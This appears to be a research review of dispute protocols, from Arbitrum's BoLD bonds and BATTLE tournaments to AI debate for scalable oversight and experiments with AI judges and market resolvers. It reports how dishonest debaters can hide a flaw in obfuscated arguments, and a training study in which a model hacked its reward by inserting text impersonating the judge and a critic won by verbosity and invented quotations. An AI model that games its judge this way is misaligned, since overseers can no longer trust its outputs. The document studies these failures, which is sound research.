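Arbitrum requires a large bond at each of three levels, as a dispute narrows from blocks of transactions to large groups of steps and then to single steps. Arbitrum's *BoLD*, a technical guide, lists these bonds as 3,600, 555 and 79 ETH (Ethereum's currency). Arbitrum based the opening bond, worth about $9 million, on the harm a false dispute could do. In October 2024 its main network held about $3.4 billion, and at 5% interest an extra week's wait would have cost the owners of those funds about $3.3 million.

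Suppose an attacker posts 36,000 ETH in bonds to back ten false results. The honest side needs 3,600 ETH to back the correct result and up to 555 ETH to dispute each false one, or up to 9,150 ETH in total. It gets its bonds back, and the attacker loses all of its own. For each further false result, the attacker loses about 6.5 times what the honest side has to lock up. A ratio of 1,000 would be safer, but Arbitrum calculates that it would require an opening bond of a million ETH, then worth $2.56 billion.

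The honest side's position would be better still if it never had to post more than the opening bond. Arbitrum's *Fraud Proof Protocols* works out this case. Let T be the attacker's budget, B the bond and P the cost of answering one false claim. The attacker can make T/B false claims, so the defence costs at most

C = (T/B) × P + B.

The cost of defence, C, is lowest when the bond, B, equals √(TP), which gives C = 2√(TP). An attacker with four times the money therefore only doubles the cost of defence. If T is 3 million ETH and P is 1.3 ETH, the best bond is about 2,000 ETH and defence costs about 4,000 ETH, roughly 1/750 of the attacker's budget.

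Even so, 9,150 ETH was about $23 million at the 2024 price, and the honest side might have only days to raise it. Arbitrum lets strangers pool their money behind a result that each of them can check by running the same software. They get their money back if they are right, but the protocol pays them no profit. Forfeited bonds go to Arbitrum's treasury, partly because paying them to the winners might encourage people to stage disputes with themselves. Arbitrum expects people with money on the network to defend it out of self-interest.

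BoLD has run on Arbitrum's two main networks since February 2025, according to The Block's *Offchain Labs releases Arbitrum BoLD protocol on mainnet for 'permissionless validation'* (2025). Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* goes through the moves of an actual challenge, but that challenge took place on Sepolia, a test network whose tokens have no value. There seems to be no public record of a BoLD challenge with real money at stake. The Sepolia challenge shows that the software can carry out the steps, but it is no evidence that honest strangers would raise thousands of ETH within days.

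### Paying for later disputes with earlier wins

*BATTLE* (Lerner and Futoransky, 2025) proposes a tournament that limits how much money an honest claimant needs at the start. Rival claimants first meet in a knockout, with one dispute per party per round. The survivor then faces everyone who still objects, in rounds of increasing size, and uses the winnings from each round to pay for the next.

Suppose each dispute needs a bond of 1 ETH and winning it earns another 1 ETH after costs. A claimant who starts with 1 ETH beats one challenger and has 2 ETH, then beats two at once and has 4 ETH, then beats four and has 8 ETH. After ten rounds she has beaten 1,023 challengers, and a million would take 20 rounds. In Reality.eth, by contrast, the honest side has to fund each doubling of the bond itself.

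People who challenge false claims get less protection. An attacker could start many tournaments at once, and an honest challenger would need more money for each. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (Lerner and Futoransky, 2025) adapts the design to the Bitcoin blockchain and limits how quickly new tournaments can open, which can also slow down honest users. The Bitcoin version is cheaper but slower. With 1,000 registered claimants, the knockout takes at least 60 waiting periods even if only one of them turns up, and each period has to be long enough that blocking a message would cost an attacker more than they could gain.

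BATTLE depends on the honest side winning every dispute. If the tribunal were right 99.9% of the time, an honest claimant would have only a 36% chance of winning all 1,023 disputes. A machine that checks one step of a computation can be that reliable, but a jury or a token vote cannot.

### When nobody can find the faulty step

Suppose an engineer argues that a bridge design is safe using 100 statements about loads, soil, wind and materials. The argument needs all 100 to be true, and one is false. Her opponent has watched a scale model of the bridge collapse, so he knows the conclusion is wrong, but every statement looks plausible to him. If he picks one at random for the judge to check, he has a 1% chance of picking the false one. Otherwise the judge confirms that the statement is true, and the engineer wins.

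Charlie never had this problem, because he ran the computation himself and could see which half was wrong. The collapse of the model is evidence against the conclusion but doesn't show which statement is wrong. A patient judge could check all 100 statements, but if each depends on 100 more, and each of those on another 100, there are a million to check.

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported that a dishonest debater could apparently build an obfuscated argument like this for every physics question they were studying. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. Suppose she wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that nobody can readily check and that has about an even chance of being true, such as "the 10^30th digit of pi is even". She then asserts two things:

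- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Together the two assertions imply F. The second is false if the digit is even, and the first is false if it is odd, so exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. She can split each assertion again in the same way, and after seven rounds she has 128 assertions, only one of them false. In an ordinary argument she would choose statements that sound relevant, such as a plausible claim about how ice floats.

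The judge can't reject every long argument just because the opponent claims it has a flaw somewhere. Even if the bridge is safe and all 100 statements are true, a dishonest opponent can claim that one is false but that he can't tell which. To the judge, this looks almost the same as a case where one statement really is false. Barnes and Christiano found that a judge would often need to be at least 99% sure about a single statement to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

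A judge may be able to recognise some obfuscated arguments. For example, a quick test can show that a very large number isn't prime even when nobody can find its factors. If a debater claims that the number is prime and splits the possible factors into ranges, the judge may realise that an opponent couldn't be expected to name the range that contains one. In physics, however, an expert may be suspicious only because the approach feels messy, which is hard to demonstrate to someone with less experience.

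A commenter on the 2020 post suggested that debaters write out their whole arguments in advance, in steps the judge could understand. Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 protocol mentioned earlier, does this. An honest opponent can go through the steps and find the wrong one, and the judge may have to check only one step. But someone has to write down all million statements in the larger bridge argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* warns that the version a human can follow may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

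### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to keep the debate short without requiring the honest opponent to find the flaw. In their prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, the opponent only has to say how likely each statement is to be true:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that she is right.
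2. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, taking into account how they depend on each other.
4. Alice picks a claim to press and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat the last three steps on that claim until it is small enough for the judge.
6. The judge rules on it. Alice gains the size of Bob's error if she named the right direction, and loses that amount if she did not.

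Alice can also earn points along the way by predicting how Bob's new probabilities will conflict with his earlier ones. This stops him from quietly changing his position. The rewards increase each round, so catching Bob in a late round makes up for earlier losses.

Suppose Alice is the engineer with one false statement. Bob gives each statement a 99% chance of being true, but says that exactly one of the 100 is false and that her conclusion therefore fails. If Alice picks a statement at random and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other. On average she gains nothing, so Bob has defended the truth without knowing which statement is false.

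Now suppose that the bridge is safe and all 100 statements are true. Bob can give the same probabilities and be completely wrong about the bridge, yet Alice gains only 0.01 by pressing any one of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee that an honest Alice will win to cases where her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong.

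The bridge argument has a ρ of 100, because a 1% doubt about each statement can add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. If two-thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most do has a ρ of 4, because at least a quarter of the supportive studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. An honest Alice wins on average, whatever Bob does, if she can find an argument with a low enough ρ and can answer every smaller claim in it.

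For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that keeps her from profiting on average from false answers, even when her argument is unstable and neither of them can find the flaw. The drawback is that Alice also loses when she is right but has only an unstable argument. Mathematical proofs often depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give mathematical claims to a proof-checking program. That would turn this part of the debate back into a dispute that a machine can settle.

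Bob may still need a lot of computation. In the proof, the amount grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each split. The factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten, so Alice can't present 100 claims at once. The proof shows that a suitable strategy for Bob exists, but it constructs that strategy by repeatedly correcting him against the right answers. Nobody would have those answers in practice, so training would have to find the strategy some other way. In the July 2026 version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the definition of stability used in an early version of the main theorem.

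### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler protocol. Alice splits her claim into parts and answers each one. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive, meaning that its ρ is above an agreed limit, she loses. Otherwise he picks one part at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that part.

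Suppose a claim counts as true if a majority of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 answers are false. Bob has about a one in four chance of picking a false one at random, even if he knows nothing about the papers. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single false answer could change the result, and Bob's chance can fall to one in 50. He would then object that the argument is too sensitive.

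The chance of catching a lie falls with each level of the argument. If every part of the argument depends on similar evidence for three levels, Bob catches a false answer in at least one in 64 debates on average. About 190 debates would then give him a 95% chance of catching it, even though the full argument has almost a million final claims.

This protocol covers the same arguments as prover-estimator debate but has stronger guarantees. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the better strategy on each question, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove this only on average over many questions, so Alice might still get away with lying on a few. Bob can also use the same method against every opponent, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable. In prover-estimator debate, his best strategy may depend on Alice's in a complicated way.

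Li and colleagues also prove that it would be hard to do much better. If the judge can only answer questions about the final claims, any protocol needs on the order of ρ^d answers to find a false one, where d is the number of levels. Changing the rules of debate therefore can't let the judge check the original bridge argument with only a few answers. A better protocol would have to use something else, such as knowledge of how the judge reaches a verdict, and they doubt that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment.

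### What both protocols assume about the judge

Both proofs assume that the judge answers small questions correctly and that everyone agrees on how those answers determine the answer to the larger question. Neither protocol would correct a judge who misunderstands the small questions.

In the three-level example, suppose Alice is rejected if Bob wins any of the 190 debates. If the judge wrongly rejects just 1% of true final claims, an honest Alice has an 85% chance of being rejected. Counting how many debates she loses would be fairer, but an honest Alice would lose about 1% and a dishonest one perhaps only 2.5%, so telling them apart reliably would take several hundred debates. More debates won't help if the judge always makes the same mistake about the same kind of claim.

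Training may add to the damage. In the worst-case result from Lechner and colleagues described earlier, a few wrong verdicts cause the learner to make many more mistakes. If the learner instead sees the answers directly and some are wrong, its error rate can end up close to the rate of wrong answers.

### Money against computation

The honest side's costs differ in what they buy and in how fast they grow:

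| | Disputed computation | Disputed argument |
|---|---|---|
| How the honest side finds the error | By running the computation again | Possibly not at all; it can give probabilities or sample at random |
| Main cost | Large bonds, fees and up to two weeks' delay | Computing for many debates, and the judge's time |
| Cost of a larger problem | 1,000 times as many steps adds ten rounds | Each extra level multiplies the number of debates by up to ρ |
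| What happens if the honest side can't pay | A false result may become final | A false answer may earn a reward |

Money is the easier problem. Strangers can verify a computation and lend money to its defender, who gets the bonds back after winning. In AI debate, the developer pays for both debaters, so a dishonest one can't win by being richer, and the developer can give the honest one more computing power. But the honest debater may still not find the flaw, and the developer can't recover what it spends searching.

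The new protocols deal with this by shifting the burden to the side making the claim. A dishonest Alice can no longer hide one false statement among 100, but an honest Alice has to find an argument that would survive a few errors. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no argument small or robust enough to check this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that people should distrust any conclusion that depends on many uncertain judgments all being right. That is reasonable advice for a judge, but an AI system that correctly believes a plan is dangerous, and has only a fragile argument for it, would lose the debate under either protocol.

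## How well AI debaters and AI judges reach correct answers

The proofs in the previous section assume that the judge gets small questions right. Experiments can test how accurate real judges are, mostly by staging debates on questions whose answers the researchers already know. They usually compare debate with letting the judge answer alone, or with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer unopposed. All the models below are older than the best ones available in December 2026, so newer AI judges may score higher.

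### Stories the judge could not read

In studies from 2023 and 2024, debate worked best when the debaters could read something the judge could not. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) asked questions about long stories. The debaters had the full text, and the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Judges were right more often after a debate than after hearing a single adviser who defended the wrong answer half the time. According to Zhang and colleagues, many errors in the tests with human advisers arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the second debater can quote a passage that the first left out.

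The single adviser was sometimes a weak baseline for debate. Julian Michael says in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the AI judge in one earlier experiment accepted the adviser's answer about 90% of the time. If the adviser is wrong in half the cases, such a judge is right only half the time. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) therefore trained a better-calibrated judge in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Its accuracy still rose as the debaters became more skilled, and debate was the only method they tested for which this gain was significant.

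A 2024 experiment led by Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind extended the tests to maths, programming, logic and questions about images. Debate's advantage shrank when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, and it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Some of the gain on story questions therefore probably came from debaters revealing passages the judge could not see, which helps a judge who lacks evidence more than one who cannot follow the reasoning.

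### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps a judge that can see the whole problem, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, and a critic running on the same model said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic.

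The score in the table averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge cannot score well by accepting everything.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in the judge's score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the prompt |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
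| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

In the three pairs with large gains, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Designers of bonded games expect a challenger to have this effect.

Elasky and colleagues explain the difference between the pairs with two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claim instead of just noting the disagreement. Both conditions failed in the other two pairs, so the experiment cannot show how much each one matters. Because the experiment included only five pairs, the explanation is still a promising hypothesis.

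A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. However, the critic could agree with the proposer, and both could win, so the experiment tests independent criticism more than the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues proposed.

### A wider gap in ability

The most important case for oversight is a judge far weaker than the debaters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes as this gap grows. They rated models on the Elo scale from chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should win about 10 games in 11. Two copies of a model argued opposite sides for three rounds, and another model judged without seeing the source text.

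More capable models were better judges on three of the four question sets, and more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judge. Engels and colleagues find this promising, but the stronger model argued both sides, so its extra skill helped the case for the truth as well as the case for the falsehood.

Engels and colleagues estimated from fitted trends that oversight by debate has a 51.7% chance of success when the overseen system is 400 points stronger than the overseer, but a judge who guesses is right 50% of the time. Their other three games had success rates between 9.4% and 13.5%, but a random player almost never wins those, so debate's higher figure doesn't show that it is the best of the four.

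The estimate is also based on only 20 questions per set, and the strongest model was a version of ChatGPT-4o from early 2025. The estimate is a reason to doubt that debate can bridge a large gap without further work, but it is weak evidence of how large a gap current models could bridge.

### People and models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can change the mind of a judge who starts with a false belief. They recruited 507 people for five experiments about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. About half of the participants in each experiment began with a false general belief about their topic. In the main test, participants chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude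 Opus 4.5, and chose again.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. The rise after debate is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.028), so debate corrected some false beliefs. But the percentages suggest groups of only 92 people for debate and 80 for the single adviser. With groups so small, a final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing, and the nine-point difference between the groups' final scores could also be chance.

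Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. They often knew the answer already, which left less for debate to correct. After reading the debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing.

Carro and colleagues also tested panels of judges, which resemble the juries in Kleros. When people read a debate and groups of them then voted without conferring, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Giving more weight to confident voters raised it to 65.3%. In a separate experiment, people discussed the question after reading the debate, and their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%.

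Discussion among AI judges helped only when the panel combined different models. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion in panels of seven judges drawn from different models, but fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus. In three-judge panels of copies, a judge who disagreed with the other two gave up a right answer more often (25.8% of cases) than a wrong one (17.7%). Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not make final verdicts significantly more accurate.

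Those AI panels were artificial because the researchers had told some judges to hold a false belief. Still, the results fit the earlier calculation for Kleros, in which a larger jury helps little when jurors share the same mistake.

### Training with a critic

The 2018 proposal uses debate to train AI systems, so debate has to make a system more accurate as it learns to win, as well as produce helpful verdicts on individual answers. The usual danger is reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well.

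Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. In one version, the judge graded each solution directly. In another, the model also played a critic, whose reward rose when the judge rejected the solution. A third version replaced the judge with the true answers, to show how well training could work with perfect grading.

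| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the loss caused by the judge's errors. Kenton and colleagues warn that this two-point gain is less certain than their statistics suggest, because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

The critic's more useful effect was to keep accuracy near its peak as training continued. Without a critic, the model learned to add text that posed as the judge or as an opponent, and about 90% of its solutions contained such text by the time training was 30% complete. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. This matters on questions without known answers, where a developer cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training then.

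But the critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials it learned to win almost every debate by writing at great length, until Kenton and colleagues limited it to 50 to 150 words. When they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it stopped doing so because it was rewarded for winning.

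Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic with access to the true answers and rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict. It learned this slowly, although a similar critic could learn to recognise correct solutions reasonably well. A critic may therefore be able to identify the right answer and still fail to convince a judge whose verdicts are noisy or hard to change. This is a problem for the hypothesis that lies are easier to refute than to tell.

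Other researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many solutions and critiques, then favouring the ones that did best with a weaker judge. On 28 programming, formal proof and puzzle questions, adding a critic generally improved accuracy, but favouring the most effective critiques had no measurable effect. In early trials, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic.

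The two findings may be compatible. Choosing the best of 20 solutions puts much less optimization pressure on a judge than a long training run does, so a fixed critic's weakness may not show up. The Arcadia sample is also too small to detect a modest benefit.

These training experiments used tasks with checkable answers, and the method may transfer poorly to questions of value or interpretation. Developers already use a similar method in mathematics. Li and colleagues mention large-scale training in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises that criticism.

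### AI models as market resolvers

Market questions are closer to ordinary disputes, because the answer depends on news reports and the wording of a rule. Kota describes AI systems that two oracle companies have built to answer them. Chainlink's system, which runs on GPT-4o, was correct on 89.3% of 1,660 settled Polymarket questions. It scored 99.7% on sports, 85.0% on cryptocurrency and 84.3% on politics. The test included only markets with more than $100,000 in trading, which tend to get more news coverage, and did not exclude events that the model might have learned about in training.

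UMA's system, OOTruthBot, costs about half a cent per question and can answer "too early" when it lacks evidence. Kota gives its accuracy as about 90% in one place and about 78% in another. The bot also compares its answers with Polymarket prices, but this check is not fully independent. Prices late in a market can reflect how traders expect UMA to rule, as they probably did in the market on whether Zelensky would wear a suit.

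The 259 disputed markets that Wen and colleagues used were harder. Each of the five models searched the Web and answered three times, and its majority answer was taken as its final answer.

| Model | Agreement with UMA's ruling |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.43% |

DeepSeek's rate of agreement with UMA's votes can differ from its accuracy. If UMA was wrong in 26 of the 259 cases (10%) and every question had two possible answers, DeepSeek's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 80% to above 99%. It would be about 80% if DeepSeek repeated all 26 mistakes, and above 99% if all 26 were among the 27 cases where it disagreed with UMA.

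The scores may also be too high even as a measure of agreement. Wen and colleagues' prompt told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision, but nothing enforced this. A model that found a news story about the ruling could have copied the ruling. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times in 96% of markets, which measures its consistency rather than its accuracy.

Wen and colleagues then tested whether models could predict disputes from the rules alone. They mixed 549 disputed markets with 549 undisputed ones, so guessing would score 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 57%, and GPT-4o scored 40%. Claude flagged about a third of the disputed markets and about a fifth of the undisputed ones. In the full data, only about four markets in 1,000 had a dispute. At that rate, fewer than one in 100 of the markets Claude flagged would be disputed.

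Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from later events, such as conflicting reports, and that the clarity of the rules is not decisive. The claim about later events is plausible, since nobody can tell from the rules that, for example, someone will propose an answer too early. The claim about clarity is harder to accept, because a model may overlook an ambiguity that traders would find once they had money at stake.

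### Voting and discussion on Kalshi questions

Kota compared voting and discussion among three AI models on 1,189 questions that Kalshi had settled. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT-5 Nano in some places and GPT-4o in others. None was a leading model by late 2026. For each question, all three received the same set of up to ten web sources.

Alone, the three models scored between 81.2% and 82.4%. A simple majority vote scored 82.9%, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence scored 83.4%. In the discussion version, each model answered, read the other two's reasoning and answered again. The final majority was right 76.1% of the time.

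Kota attributes the drop to "persuasive error propagation", in which a confident model with the wrong answer persuades the others to abandon the right one. This happened far too rarely to explain the drop. After reading each other's reasoning, the models changed only 88 of their 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, for a net loss of two correct answers.

Most of the gap existed before the discussion began. Working back from those changes shows that each model was right only about 75% or 76% of the time in the first round, well below its score when tested alone. The discussion version used different prompts, which may explain the lower scores. The experiment therefore gives a good reason to prefer that voting system to that discussion system, but almost no evidence that discussion itself does harm.

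It also didn't test AI debate. No model had to defend the opposing answer or gained anything by exposing a mistake, and the models that exchanged arguments also cast the deciding votes, like jurors who deliberate before voting. Its poor result therefore doesn't predict a poor result for debate before an outside judge.

### Why three models were little better than one

Voting added only one percentage point because the models tended to get the same questions wrong. If each had been right 82% of the time and made mistakes independently, the majority would have been right about 91% of the time. But when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. The correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones.

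One question was whether a US budget bill that became law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. The sources implied cuts of roughly $825 billion, which all three models identified, but they answered "No" because no source confirmed that the bill had become law. Kalshi's answer was "Yes". In another case, all three models answered that the actor Glen Powell had not hosted *Saturday Night Live*, because none of the sources mentioned that he had.

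The shared sources probably made the errors more alike. Three models that lack the same article will make the same mistake even if they reason differently. Kota's design cannot separate this effect from similarities in how the models reason. Letting each model search for itself would make votes more useful if missing articles caused much of the overlap in errors, but would help much less if the models share habits of reasoning.

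### Disagreement as a reason to escalate

Voting hardly improved the answers, but it was a good way to identify doubtful ones. Kota divided the questions by whether the models agreed and by whether their average stated confidence was above or below the median of 0.91.

| | Higher confidence | Lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 97.87% right (563 questions) | 75.42% right (415 questions) |
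| Two against one | 56.52% right (46 questions) | 58.18% right (165 questions) |

Kota proposes settling the top-left group automatically and sending the rest to people. That would cover 47% of the questions, with 12 errors among 563 answers. Settling every unanimous question would cover 82%, but accuracy would fall to 88.3%. When the models disagreed, their confidence did not predict which model was right.

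Carro and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern among people. Those who had read a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 75.0% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only 28% of the judgments were that confident.

A system could send a question for review when models disagree, without waiting for somebody to pay for a dispute. This would miss mistakes that all the models share, such as the one about Glen Powell, unless their confidence was also low. Kota also did not test what happens when someone tries to fool the models, for example by planting a false news story where all of them will find it.

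An accuracy of 97.87% is also low for a system that has to post bonds. If people caught every error, an AI proposer on Polymarket with that record would lose an average of about $16 in bonds per answer and earn a $2 reward for each correct one.

Automatic challenges would lose money too. Suppose ten of every 1,000 proposed answers are false, and the models are equally reliable on true and false ones. They would flag nearly all ten false answers, but also about 21 true ones, so only a third of their challenges would be correct. To break even under UMA's bonds, two-thirds would have to be correct, which means the models would have to be right about 99.5% of the time. Until then, they could still cut the number of answers a human checker has to read from 1,000 to about 31.
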